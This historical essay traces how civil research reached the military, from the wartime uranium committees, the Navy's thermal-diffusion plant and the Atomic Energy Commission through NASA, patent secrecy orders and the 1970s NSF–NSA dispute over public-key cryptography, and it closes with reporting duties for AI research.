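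From 30 April to 15 July is 76 days. The MAUD Committee warned that any considerable delay would put the weapon back by an equal amount. On that assumption, the Hiroshima bomb would have been ready around 22 May 1945 instead of 6 August. That would have been too late for the war in Europe, because Germany surrendered on 8 May, but it could have affected the war against Japan, because the battle for Okinawa was still going on. The delay Briggs caused was probably shorter than 76 days, because two academy reviews had failed to persuade Bush that a bomb was practical and he might well have wanted a third in any case.

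On 9 October, Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, and to discuss construction with the Army, but not to begin production without checking with him again. He restricted policy matters to six people, none of whom represented the Navy: himself, Vice President Wallace, Bush, Conant, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall.

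### How Bush connected civil science to the armed forces

The NDRC was meant to ensure that civil findings reached the military. Bush proposed it to Roosevelt on 12 June 1940, and it existed by the end of the month. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes a committee of eight: five civilian scientists and research leaders, the commissioner of patents, and one representative each from the Army and the Navy. It contracted research out to universities and companies rather than doing its own. Its money came from the president's own budget, so it did not depend on the armed forces for funding.

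The Army and Navy sent the NDRC lists of problems they lacked the staff or funds to study. According to NIST, the NDRC added projects of its own, some despite early indifference or even opposition from the services. Each division had military liaison officers who followed its projects from the first experiment to large-scale purchase. Bush later wrote that most of the worthwhile programmes began when civilian specialists met officers who knew the problem in the field. Civil scientists no longer had to guess what would interest the military, because they worked directly with officers who had the relevant problems.

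In June 1941 Roosevelt placed the NDRC inside the larger Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), headed by Bush. The NDRC's job had been to prove that a device was useful and then hand it over. The OSRD could also develop devices, and it added medical research. It eventually spent over $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts.

The arrangement worked best for radar. British visitors brought a new device for generating microwaves in the autumn of 1940, and the NDRC opened a laboratory at MIT in November. Its staff were testing radar sets on the roof by January, and in February the Army asked for experimental sets for its aircraft. By 1945 the military had bought more than $3 billion worth of radar.

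Military testers sometimes misused new equipment or drew the wrong conclusions from it, so the OSRD had to send scientists into the field to help. Liaison officers also changed jobs so often that scientists repeatedly had to start over with new ones. Security rules limited what the NDRC's divisions could tell each other.

Uranium was an exception to much of this. The uranium committee lost its two officers in June 1940 and its only member from a military laboratory in 1941. Late that year Bush moved the work out of the NDRC and ran it directly from the OSRD. The Army was involved first at the top, through Stimson and Marshall, and then as a builder. It took responsibility for the bomb project in 1942, and the OSRD transferred its remaining research contracts on 1 May 1943. Gross and Sampat count over 100 OSRD contracts for fission research, worth $19 million. The Army kept the project until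 a civil body, the Atomic Energy Commission, replaced it after the war. Whatever Briggs had done with the British papers, civil scientists handed their uranium research over to the Army fairly completely.

### The Navy's method of separating uranium

Barriers to sharing information within the bomb project caused a different delay. In 1940 Philip Abelson, a physicist at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, was trying to separate uranium isotopes with heat, using a method called liquid thermal diffusion. He put a liquid uranium compound under pressure in the narrow space between two upright pipes, one inside the other. Steam heated the inner pipe and water cooled the outer one. The lighter uranium-235 tended to gather near the hot wall, where the liquid rose, so the liquid at the top of the column became slightly richer in it. A taller column separated more.

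Briggs's committee was briefly interested in the method in 1940 but decided it was not worth pursuing. The MAUD Committee dismissed it too. Abelson moved to the Naval Research Laboratory, where the physicist Ross Gunn wanted uranium as a fuel for submarines. A reactor could run on slightly enriched uranium, so a simple process that enriched it only slightly suited the Navy.

The laboratory was on poor terms with Bush's organisation. It regarded the NDRC as a competitor, according to Gross and Sampat, and Bush responded by winning support from other Navy offices. Gunn had sat on the Uranium Committee until 1941, when Bush dropped him under a policy of excluding Army and Navy staff from the organisation's sections. In March 1942 Roosevelt told Bush to leave the Navy out of the bomb project.

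The Army still knew something of the Navy's work. General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the project in September 1942, visited the Navy laboratory that year, and his scientific advisers reviewed Abelson's results. But they wanted a process that could take natural uranium all the way to bomb-grade material. Thermal diffusion was impractical for this because it needed enormous amounts of steam and became very slow at higher enrichments. The Army therefore funded other methods, and the Navy continued alone. By early 1944 it was building a plant with 100 columns at the Philadelphia Navy Yard.

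Abelson wanted Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Army's bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, to know about the plant. He later recalled that he passed the news in the balcony of a Washington cinema to a Navy man bound for Los Alamos. That spring Oppenheimer asked for the Navy's reports, and in late April he wrote to Groves suggesting that thermal diffusion could be used to enrich natural uranium slightly, short of bomb grade, and supply it to the Army's struggling plants.

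The arithmetic is simple. Natural uranium is 0.71% uranium-235. If a plant can process a fixed amount of uranium each day, and recovers a fixed share of the uranium-235 in it, then feeding it material at 0.89% raises its output by a factor of

0.89 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 1.25

or about 25%, with no change to the plant itself.

Groves approved the idea in June 1944. In July, contractors began work on a plant code-named S-50 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. To save time they copied the Navy's design, with 2,142 columns, each 48 feet (15 metres) tall. Part of the plant was running by mid-September, but it leaked repeatedly, and in October it made only about ten pounds of enriched material. In June 1945 it made nearly 13,000 pounds. A second plant enriched this material to about 23% uranium-235, and a third enriched it to nearly 90%.

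S-50 is usually credited with bringing the Hiroshima bomb forward by about a week. The gain was small for such a large plant, mainly because it ran at full output for only a few months. Groves testified in 1954 that the project had blundered by failing to consider thermal diffusion as one stage in a longer process, and he wrote in his memoirs that with more foresight he would have built the plant earlier and bigger.

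Scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory showed their results to the Army, withheld nothing, and later went out of their way to spread what they had found. Groves had the information in 1942, much as Briggs had the British papers in 1941, but the person who saw the best use for it was elsewhere, and compartmentation made it less likely to reach him. Without the Navy's persistence and Abelson's willingness to bend the rules, Oppenheimer would have had no working design to recommend. If thermal diffusion could have started a year earlier, the Navy's exclusion probably caused a longer delay than the safe did, though it is hard to be sure because the other plants were not yet ready in 1943 to use the uranium that thermal diffusion enriched.

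### The German Post Office

The German Post Office, a civil agency, funded its own atomic research. Its minister, Wilhelm Ohnesorge, was eager to add nuclear physics to the ministry's existing research on television and telephone technology. The Post Office paid for work at the private Berlin laboratory of the inventor Manfred von Ardenne. This work was separate from the main uranium project, which Army Ordnance, the office that developed the army's weapons, took over at the start of the war.

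Fritz Houtermans, a physicist on von Ardenne's staff, was a former Communist who had spent more than two years in Soviet prisons before Stalin's police handed him to the Gestapo. He could not easily get a government post, and the private laboratory gave him a job. In August 1941 he finished a report on chain reactions that suggested a way to avoid separating uranium-235 from uranium-238. In a reactor running on natural uranium, some of the uranium-238 would absorb neutrons and turn into a new element that fissioned like uranium-235. Because this was a different element, ordinary chemistry could separate it from the uranium.

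The new element was plutonium, which Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley had identified in February 1941. By May the group had shown that it was 1.7 times as likely to fission as uranium-235. By late summer a scientist employed by the German Post Office had worked out in theory what the Americans had found by experiment. The MAUD Committee had just dismissed the same idea.

Accounts differ on how widely the report circulated. Houtermans said after the war that he had tried to keep its implications quiet, while von Ardenne remembered sending copies to leading physicists. Its circulation may have mattered little to Army Ordnance, because Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist on the army's own project, had told Ordnance in July 1940 that a reactor could turn uranium-238 into a new explosive. He had in mind the short-lived element that decays into plutonium rather than plutonium itself, but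 the principle was the same. In February 1942 an Army Ordnance survey discussed plutonium as a bomb material and put the critical mass at 10 to 100 kg. Three months earlier, the American academy had estimated 2 to 100 kg for uranium-235.

The historian Mark Walker argues that the German army understood the basic idea well enough and decided in early 1942 that no bomb could be ready in time to affect the war. It then handed the project to civilian research bodies. If Walker is right, the German effort failed at the last of the five steps. The rivalry between the Post Office and the army wasted some effort, but even if the right officials had read Houtermans's report, they would still have lacked the factories, labour and raw materials that a bomb required.

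In the spring of 1941 Houtermans asked a colleague who was leaving Germany to warn the Americans to hurry, because many German physicists were working on a uranium bomb under Werner Heisenberg. Rudolf Ladenburg, a physicist at Princeton, wrote down the warning and sent it to Briggs in April. Bush asked for the first academy review at about that time, although Gosling attributes the request to Lawrence's complaints.

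The message also said that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work because he feared what success would bring. The journalist Thomas Powers built on this claim in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), which argues that Heisenberg deliberately kept the project from succeeding. That would be a true case of scientists hiding a route to the bomb from their own government, but Walker and most other historians reject his argument. In February 1942 Heisenberg told senior German officials in a lecture that a reactor could produce a new explosive of enormous power.

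## Laws that oblige civil agencies to tell the military

In August 1946 Congress moved atomic research from the Army to the civil Atomic Energy Commission, which started work in early 1947. During the war, the armed forces had depended on Bush's committees and Roosevelt's support to receive civil findings. Congress now made sharing such findings with them a legal duty. It imposed a similar duty on NASA in 1958. A 1951 law also let defence bodies see inventions by people with no connection to the government.

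| Law | Who must tell whom | What triggers the duty | Who settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | The Commission and the armed forces tell each other | A committee of officers thinks the matter has a military use | The president, if the secretary of war or of the navy appeals |
| Space Act, 1958 | NASA and the Defense Department tell each other | A discovery has value to the other side, or the matter concerns space or aeronautics | The president, if either side appeals |
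| Invention Secrecy Act, 1951 | The patent office tells defence agencies | The patent commissioner thinks publication might harm national security | The secretary of commerce, if the inventor appeals |

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put a commission of five civilians in charge of the American atomic programme, including the manufacture and storage of bombs. The Army and Navy sent representatives to a Military Liaison Committee, which the Commission had to consult and keep "fully informed" on every atomic matter that the committee thought had a military use. In return, the committee had to keep the Commission fully informed of the services' own atomic work. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who proposed the committee, did not want it to meet "a single closed door", according to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons*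 (1978). The Act also required a member of the armed forces to run the Commission's weapons division.

If the committee thought the Commission's action or inaction was harming the armed forces' ability to do their job, it could complain to the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy. Either secretary could take the complaint to the president, whose decision was final. The Act gave the Commission no matching right to appeal against the services.

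The Act also created a category of secret called restricted data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the uranium or plutonium for them, or generating atomic power, except what the Commission decided was safe to publish. Restricted data is secret from the start, whereas other information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The definition does not depend on who produced the information, so a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home would in principle have created restricted data. Anyone who passed it on with reason to believe that it would help a foreign country could be imprisoned for ten years, or executed if they intended to injure the United States.

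The Commission, a civil agency, controlled this information, so officers needed its agreement to learn about their most powerful weapon. Even a written report to President Truman on the stockpile, in April 1947, left a blank for the number of bombs. The Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, told him the figure in person. There were about 13, and none was assembled.

### What each side complained of

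According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, an official Commission history published in 1972, the Commission and the liaison committee did not hold their first full meeting until 30 April 1947, partly because the Senate had spent months fighting over the commissioners' appointments. By then the officers were impatient to learn what the weapons division was doing. The Commission gave them a long agenda that included bomb tests, reactors, nuclear propulsion and medical research. It considered all its work to have some bearing on military uses, so it did not have to decide what was relevant.

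The next quarrel was over how many people in the armed forces could see restricted data. The officers thought the Commission treated its control of the information as "a sort of sacred trust" that came before military needs. The Commission could not see why thousands of service members needed access, but it agreed to accept the services' own clearances if their background checks met its standards. Meanwhile, the committee's chairman, General Lewis Brereton, and the head of the weapons division, General James McCormack, worried that the secrecy had left military planners knowing too little about atomic weapons to give the Joint Chiefs of Staff sound advice.

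The Commission also complained about being left out. In November 1947 one of its members, Lewis Strauss, learned by chance that the Air Force and the unit that trained bomb crews would hold an exercise with atomic weapons within days, and it was too late to send observers. Lilienthal accepted that this was an oversight. He also pointed out that the services had struggled to get weapons information from the Army's own bomb project just after the war, when no civil agency was involved.

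The Commission once gave the military a warning it had not asked for. In April 1947 Commissioner Strauss noticed that there seemed to be no system to monitor the air for radioactivity from foreign bomb tests. His assistant, a former naval officer, found that many offices were interested but none was responsible. The Commission formally raised the matter in June with the liaison committee, the channel the law provided, but the Air Force took on the job only after Strauss appealed in person to the heads of the armed forces in September. Two years later, the United States detected the first Soviet atomic explosion within weeks.

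### Who should hold the bombs

The longest dispute was over who should hold the bombs. On 12 November 1947 Brereton asked the Commission to hand over all completed weapons, arguing that the armed forces could not be ready to use bombs that someone else held. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, replied that the bombs were still closer to laboratory devices than to factory products. Scientists had to inspect them to keep them working, and often found ways to improve them in the process.

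General Kenneth Nichols, who took over the special weapons unit in 1948, argued that a bomb was reliable only if the people who would use it in battle had already taken it apart and repaired it. He also wanted every weapon in a war plan under a single command. Donald Carpenter, a businessman who became the liaison committee's first civilian chairman that spring, suggested that the services hold the bombs and let scientists examine them. This answered much of Bradbury's technical objection but did not satisfy Lilienthal, who thought civilians should hold the bombs as a matter of principle.

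The Soviet blockade of Berlin in June 1948 made it urgent to settle who would keep the bombs. On 21 July both sides put their case to Truman. Carpenter read out a long memorandum while the president squirmed in his chair, and Lilienthal then spoke informally. Two days later, a little over eight months after Brereton's letter, Truman told James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, that the Commission would keep them. He announced the decision the next day without sending Forrestal an advance copy of the statement.

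Some of the disagreement arose because information had not spread within the military. In April the Commission and Nichols's unit had worked out an emergency procedure for handing over the bombs, and Lilienthal said that tests showed an order from the president could reach the bomb base in New Mexico within thirty minutes. The secretary of the army, who was arguing that the existing system was too slow, seemed not to know about the procedure at a meeting in late June.

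Truman's decision remained official policy for longer than it was followed in practice. By 1950, according to the Department of Defense history, one storage site had 11 Commission employees and about 500 military staff, who did most of the inspection and maintenance. That summer, after war began in Korea, Truman let the services take bombs without their nuclear cores overseas. In April 1951 he approved the transfer of a few complete weapons. Gordon Dean, the Commission's new chairman, had somehow found out about the request and telephoned the White House, but Truman had already decided. The Defense Department did not get full custody of the weapons at its own sites until 1959.

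### The argument over war plans

In the spring of 1948 the Commission tested new bomb designs at Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll. The first exploded with the force of 37,000 tons of TNT, compared with about 20,000 for the Nagasaki bomb. This was probably the most important weapons finding of the Commission's early years, and the armed forces learned of it quickly. Officers and scientists ran the tests together, and in June the leading Los Alamos scientists took part in a Pentagon briefing on the results. The military was slower to use the finding. In January 1949 it asked for a "substantially increased" supply of bombs but still could not say exactly how many.

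In April Lilienthal told the liaison committee that he could not recommend a substantial increase to the president without knowing something about the war plans behind it. Firm numbers arrived in May, and the Commission estimated that meeting them would cost at least $230 million. Lilienthal suspected the figures had little basis. Hewlett and Duncan partly support him, noting that the committee's chairman had toured the Commission's factories to find out how much they could produce and used the answers in his request. But they add that the military also had to weigh bombing plans and changing weapon designs, which it had not explained to the Commission. The Commission's staff thought the committee asked for so much detail that it must be trying to second-guess them.

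In July 1949 Truman ordered a review by the secretaries of state and defense and the Commission's chairman, Lilienthal, and gave all three access to all relevant information, however sensitive. The review's draft recommended building many more bombs. Lilienthal still saw no evidence to justify them, but the news of the Soviet test in September effectively ended the argument.

*Atomic Shield* is the Commission's own account and may favour it, but the complaints on both sides were about access, possession and planning. None concerned a breakthrough that the Commission had hidden, and by 1949 the civil side could not find out what the information was for.

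### NASA's duty to share discoveries

When Sputnik went up, the armed forces had most of America's experience with rockets, but President Eisenhower chose a civil agency to run the main space programme. American Spacecraft's *Response to Sputnik*, which reproduces a chapter by Homer Newell, an early head of space science at NASA, gives several reasons. An open programme would display American leadership and look less threatening to other countries, and Eisenhower did not want to enlarge the Pentagon. Critics in Congress complained that his draft law did not clearly separate civil from military work and had no formal way to settle disputes.

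The *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* left weapons and military operations to the Defense Department and told the president to decide doubtful cases. One of its eight aims for American space work was to make discoveries of "military value or significance" available to defence agencies, and to have those agencies tell NASA about discoveries of value to it. But space work had to serve only "one or more" of the eight aims, so a programme could comply by expanding human knowledge without telling the military anything.

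Another clause more firmly required NASA and the Defense Department to keep each other "fully and currently informed" through a liaison committee, which had equal numbers from each side and a chairman chosen by the president. Unlike the 1946 law, this one let either side appeal to the president. NASA also had to share its results as widely as was practicable and appropriate. The committee lasted until 1965, but the duty to keep each other informed is still law.

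Newell thought the committee was too far from the daily work to be much use. Many of NASA's first scientists had come from military rocket projects and talked directly to their old colleagues. According to the part of Newell's history on American Spacecraft, NASA and the military set up a working group in May 1959, with five members from each, that met monthly and routinely exchanged lists of space projects. Such lists make it harder to stay silent about a result, as the disclosure models predict.

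### The quarrel over the shape of the Earth

The exchange of lists did not settle what NASA could publish. The hardest case was geodesy, the science of measuring the Earth. A satellite's speed and path change slightly as it passes over denser and lighter regions. By tracking these changes from the ground, scientists can work out the planet's shape and gravity, and the relative positions of places on different continents.

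Geologists wanted these positions to test new theories that the Earth's crust moves, and the military wanted them to aim missiles. If a map puts a target 500 metres from its true position, a missile that flies perfectly will still miss by 500 metres. Errors in the gravity data would push it further off course.

American scientists had already committed themselves to openness. During the International Geophysical Year, a joint research programme of 1957 and 1958, many countries tracked satellites together on the understanding that everyone would see the results. Defence officials thought it foolish to give potential enemies data they would otherwise have to collect themselves. When NASA's deputy head, Hugh Dryden, asked the National Academy of Sciences what the country had promised, he received a stack of paper three centimetres thick, which showed a general understanding that the United States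 would publish.

In November 1960 the Defense Department announced a shared satellite called Anna, after the initials of the Army, Navy, NASA and Air Force, but the dispute continued. Scientists lobbied the president's science adviser, and Congressman Joseph Karth held hearings. In a settlement that Newell likened to apartheid, the two sides finally agreed to run separate programmes and cooperate when it suited them. NASA would publish its results, and the Defense Department would decide alone what to do with its own.

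The Space Act was little help here because it required NASA both to publish and to assist defence, without ranking the two duties. The military could read NASA's results like everyone else, so NASA was not withholding anything from it. Civil scientists had no right to the military's measurements and went without them.

### Why gamma-ray bursts took six years to publish

People often cite the discovery of gamma-ray bursts as an example of military secrecy holding back science. The United States began launching the Vela satellites in 1963 to watch for secret nuclear tests in space, and Los Alamos, then a laboratory of the Atomic Energy Commission, supplied the detectors. On 2 July 1967 the detectors recorded a flash of gamma rays that did not look like one from a bomb. Los Alamos scientists did not announce the discovery of the bursts, which come from far outside the solar system, until June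 1973.

Secrecy does not seem to have caused the delay. Ray Klebesadel, who led the work, later wrote a history of the discovery with the astronomer Jerry Bonnell, and by their account the data were never classified. Nobody noticed the 1967 flash until 1969, when Klebesadel and a colleague went through the old records. They then had to show that it did not come from the Sun or the Earth, which they could do by comparing when the same flash reached different satellites. For two satellites a distance d apart, the difference in arrival time is

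Δt = d cos θ / c

where c is the speed of light and θ is the angle between the direction of the source and the line joining the satellites. The Velas could be about 240,000 km apart, so the difference was at most 0.8 seconds, and the satellites of 1967 could not time a flash precisely enough to use it.

Newer satellites could, and the 1973 paper used 16 bursts that they recorded between July 1969 and July 1972. About two of the six years passed before anyone saw the flash in the records. Collecting better data took roughly three more, and publication took less than one. Military ownership may still have mattered a little, because outside astronomers could not search the records. But the main obstacle was that nobody was looking for the bursts. NASA had recorded some with its own satellite and found them only after hearing about the Los Alamos results.

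### How a patent application becomes secret

The third law applies to people who have never worked for the government. An inventor who wants a patent has to explain the invention in full, and the patent office normally publishes the explanation. The government can block publication with a secrecy order. It issued thousands of these orders during the Second World War and lifted 6,575 of them afterwards. But by 1951 nearly 2,400 were again in force, according to the *Invention Secrecy Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. That year Congress made the power permanent.

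An application goes through four stages:

1. **Screening.** Patent office staff check new applications for anything sensitive. If the government has a stake in the invention, for example because it paid for the research, the agency concerned can ask for an order directly.
2. **Referral.** If the patent commissioner thinks that publication "might" harm national security, the office shows the application to the Defense Department, the Energy Department and other defence agencies.
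3. **Decision.** If an agency concludes that publication "would" cause harm, the commissioner must issue a secrecy order and has no power to overrule the agency.
4. **Renewal.** An order lasts up to a year in peacetime, and the agency can renew it.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2016) explains that while a secrecy order lasts, the patent office withholds the patent and the inventor may not reveal the invention. An inventor who breaks the order can go to prison for up to two years and lose the right to a patent. The inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce and claim compensation. To stop people from avoiding the system by applying abroad, the law also requires them to get a licence or wait six months before filing in another country.

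Few patent office employees screen applications for secrecy. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) quotes a former commissioner, Robert Stoll, who told a court that secrecy work involved "only a few dozen" of about 10,000 employees. The office receives some 600,000 applications a year. If 36 people shared them equally, each would have to screen nearly 17,000, so they must dismiss most applications very quickly.

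### The number of secrecy orders

The federation obtains yearly counts from the patent office. FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives these figures for the five fiscal years to September 2024:

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | In force at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

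IPWatchdog's figure of about 50 secrecy orders a year fits 2020 and 2021 but is far too low for 2024, when roughly one patent application in 1,700 received an order. The Navy asked for 168 of that year's new orders and the Air Force for 113. The NSA, whose orders on cryptography inventions caused a public row in the 1970s, asked for two.

Part of the increase came from applications that contained classified information, on which new orders rose from 8 in 2023 to 103 in 2024. Another 145 were of the mildest type, which mainly restricts exports. The strictest type, a general ban on disclosure, rose from 26 to 102. It is not clear from the figures why all three rose at once. Defence agencies may have found more applications that concerned them, or may just have cleared a backlog.

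Over the five years agencies lifted 81 orders, or about 16 a year, and at that rate it would take some 400 years to clear the 6,471 now in force. Most cover inventions the government helped develop, but some, known as "John Doe" orders, fall on private inventors whose work it had no part in. There were 39 of these in 2017, according to FAS (2017), and 43 in 2018, about half of that year's new orders. Aftergood (2007), in *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly in 2007*, calls them a constitutional anomaly because they restrict private speech, and notes that nobody had successfully challenged them in court.

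The government does not publish its current criteria for these orders, as FAS points out. Under a 1971 list that Aftergood made public in 2010, reviewers were to look out for solar cells more than 20% efficient, a level that ordinary rooftop panels now exceed.

The counts do not separate orders by technology, so outsiders cannot tell how many concern AI. The system probably misses most important AI research, because companies that keep their training methods as trade secrets never file an application, and university groups that post their results online do so before any reviewer could intervene.

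### Who decides what is relevant

Under all three laws, the military usually hears about a finding only after someone on the civil side has judged it relevant. This weakness is most serious for patents. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 600 of a year's 600,000 applications matter to defence and the screeners refer 80% of them. The other 120 are published, and the defence agencies never learn that they missed anything. Checking would be laborious, because specialists who reread a random 1% of the applications that were not referred, about 6,000 documents, would expect to find only about one of the 120.

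Under the Space Act, NASA has to recognise the military value of its own discoveries. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was better in principle because it let the military liaison committee decide what was relevant, but the committee's officers could judge only the work they had heard about. In practice, both agencies avoided the problem by showing the military their work before anyone had sorted it by relevance. The Atomic Energy Commission treated everything as relevant and ran its tests with officers present, and NASA exchanged lists of projects with the military.

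No comparable general duty seems to cover AI research today, though existing laws cover parts of it. NASA has to share AI work that concerns space or aeronautics, and the government can impose a secrecy order on an AI invention if someone tries to patent it. A workable nuclear bomb design would be restricted data even if an AI model produced it. NSF's grantees must report results that might need classification. But if a civil agency paid for a better way to spot submarines in satellite images, and nobody thought it needed to be secret, no statute would require the agency to tell the Navy.

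The closest thing to a general reporting duty was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies, but not civil agencies, to tell the Commerce Department when they trained very large models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and his own order of June 2026 relies on developers to volunteer.

The 1946 law went much further with private inventors, requiring anyone who made an invention useful for atomic weapons to report it to the Commission within 60 days of realising this, unless they had already described it in a patent application. A similar rule for AI would be hard to write, because few inventions help to make an atomic bomb, but a better method for training AI models could improve a translation program, a hospital scanner or a drone. A duty to report everything with military value would cover much of the field, and the defence bodies would face the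 same problem as the patent office's few dozen screeners.

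## The dispute over cryptography research between the NSF and the NSA

In the 1970s no law required the NSF to tell the NSA about research in cryptography, the science of keeping messages secret, or let the NSA stop the NSF from funding it. In 1975 a scientist with an NSF grant asked whether the NSA had sole legal authority to fund such research. The NSF's lawyers looked for a rule giving the NSA that authority and found none, according to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*.

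Within two years, NSF grants had helped pay for what was probably the most important advance in cryptography since the Second World War. The NSF did not hide this work from the NSA, and even let the agency read grant applications. The NSA complained that foreign governments could read the results too.

### How public-key cryptography works

Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages used to need a shared secret key, which someone had to deliver in advance. The number of keys rises quickly as more people join. A network of 1,000 banks would need 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 keys for every pair to write privately.

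In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way around this, known as public-key cryptography. Each bank would have a public key, which anyone could use to scramble a message to it, and a private key, which only the bank could use to unscramble it. The 1,000 banks would then need only 1,000 pairs of keys and no couriers. Diffie and Hellman did not have a complete system of this kind, but Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found one in 1977. Their system, RSA, takes its name from their initials. A toy version has four steps:

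1. The bank picks two prime numbers, 2 and 11, and multiplies them to get 22.
2. It subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results: 1 × 10 = 10. It then needs two numbers whose product is one more than a multiple of 10, and chooses 7 and 3, because 7 × 3 = 21. It publishes 22 and 7 as its public key and keeps 3 as its private key.
3. A customer who wants to send the number 4 raises it to the power 7, which gives 16,384, divides by 22 and sends the remainder, 16.
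4. The bank raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, divides by 22 and finds the remainder, 4.

An eavesdropper who can factor 22 into 2 and 11 can work out the private key just as the bank did. Factoring 22 is easy, but nobody knew a practical way to factor the product of two primes of 100 digits or more.

Part of the NSA's job was to read foreign governments' messages, and any government could now learn from a journal how to make its messages much harder to read. The agency accepted that Diffie and Hellman had not seen any secret papers. It still regarded their technique as classified, according to an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes.

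### What the NSF agreed to

Hellman had an NSF grant. In the spring of 1977, two NSA officials, David Boak and Cecil Corry, went to see John Pasta, who ran computer research at the NSF. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), a once-secret history written for NSA staff, dates the visit to April, but Wallerstein dates it to May. Pasta thought academic freedom was at stake. The NSF agreed to send the NSA its cryptography proposals for comment, but kept the final decision and said it would not accept objections without reasons.

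That condition was a serious obstacle because the NSA's reasons would usually be secret. If the NSA explained that a proposal threatened one of its codebreaking methods, it would have to reveal that method to a civil official.

From the early 1970s, the NSA occasionally read NSF grant applications, supposedly to judge their technical merit. One of them was Rivest's. According to Johnson, it was worded so generally that the NSA did not spot the threat and returned it without comment. Rivest and his colleagues used the grant to develop RSA. *Scientific American* described the system in August 1977, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the full report.

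The Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the Navy, had also paid for some of the work, so one part of the Defense Department had helped produce a result that another wanted to keep secret. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in July 1977, went to the head of the office to make sure it would consult the NSA about such grants in future.

This was a failure at the first of the five steps, recognising a finding's significance, even though the NSA's reviewers knew far more about codes than anyone at the NSF. They probably saw nothing alarming because Rivest did not yet know what he would find.

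### GCHQ's secret discovery

The NSA had good reason to recognise RSA when it appeared, because GCHQ, its British counterpart, had already invented something very similar. In 1970 James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, but he had no practical method. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had joined GCHQ a couple of months earlier, found one in late 1973. It was a special case of RSA in which the same number serves as both parts of the public key. In 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. Diffie and Hellman published the same method two years later.

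GCHQ kept all of this secret until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. It seems to have made little use of the idea at first, because the computers of the day were too slow for the calculations. Johnson does not name GCHQ, and writes only that someone "within the cryptologic community" had found the RSA technique five years before MIT. That timing roughly fits Cocks's work.

Here a security body withheld a discovery from civil science for more than two decades. Civil scientists lost little time, because RSA came less than four years after Cocks's discovery. But American civil grants paid researchers to rediscover what an allied government already knew.

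The British work shows that the NSA's alarm was based on knowledge of what the method could do, but it also weakens the argument for suppressing the American papers. Two groups independently reached the same idea within seven years, so Soviet mathematicians could probably have reached it too, and they would not have published it.

### A threatening letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, an engineering society that had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference at Cornell University. Meyer warned that publishing work on codes could break the law on arms exports, which treated code equipment as munitions. He gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA.

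Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who thought that publication was legal. By Hellman's account, Schwartz added that Stanford would defend him in court but could not pay a fine or serve a prison sentence for him. Schwartz also thought that a tenured professor could survive a long court case better than graduate students could, so Hellman presented the work of two of his students at the October conference while they stood on stage. The government took no action in response.

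Inman denied that the NSA had tried to suppress the papers. The scientists had thought the agency was behind Meyer's letter, but a Senate committee found that Meyer had written it on his own initiative. Johnson agrees with the committee, but adds that people inside the NSA were considering the same use of the export rules at the time.

The law on patents was clearer, because a defence agency can have the patent office forbid an inventor to disclose an application. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that George Davida, a professor there, had invented. Six months later the patent office told Davida that he could go to prison for two years if he revealed the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. Its letter gave no reason, time limit or information about whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received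 a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler that they planned to sell.

Both cases caused an outcry in the press. The government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October. A secrecy order on RSA would have been pointless, because the article in *Scientific American* had appeared four months before MIT applied for the patent in December 1977.

### Lost intelligence against commerce and privacy

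Inman argued that publishing cryptography research might cause the country to lose intelligence without the public ever knowing. Published research could give foreign governments codes that the NSA could not break, alert them to weaknesses in the codes they already used, or help them attack American codes. The last danger was especially serious because code machines stay in use for so long that one paper could expose decades of messages. Wallerstein notes that in 1982 the United States still used some equipment from soon after the Second World War, while the NSA was designing equipment to last until 2030. Publication is also irreversible, whereas a delayed paper can still come out later.

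Inman also doubted that anyone needed the research. He later told Corrigan-Gibbs that the main buyers of encryption in the 1970s were governments, and that nearly all the others were drug dealers. The NSA already made codes for the American government and did not want to protect drug dealers.

In a memo to Schwartz, Hellman accepted that secrecy about codes had helped the Allies win the Second World War. But by 1977 companies were moving their records and money onto computers, and he thought weak commercial codes were themselves a threat to national security. He also mentioned a remote danger that computers would make police-state surveillance possible.

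The NSA had recently learned that the Soviet Union was collecting large amounts of information from the telephone calls of American officials and defence companies, which supported part of this argument. Wallerstein adds that foreign agents might cause economic chaos by altering computer data, in which case too much secrecy about codes could harm national security.

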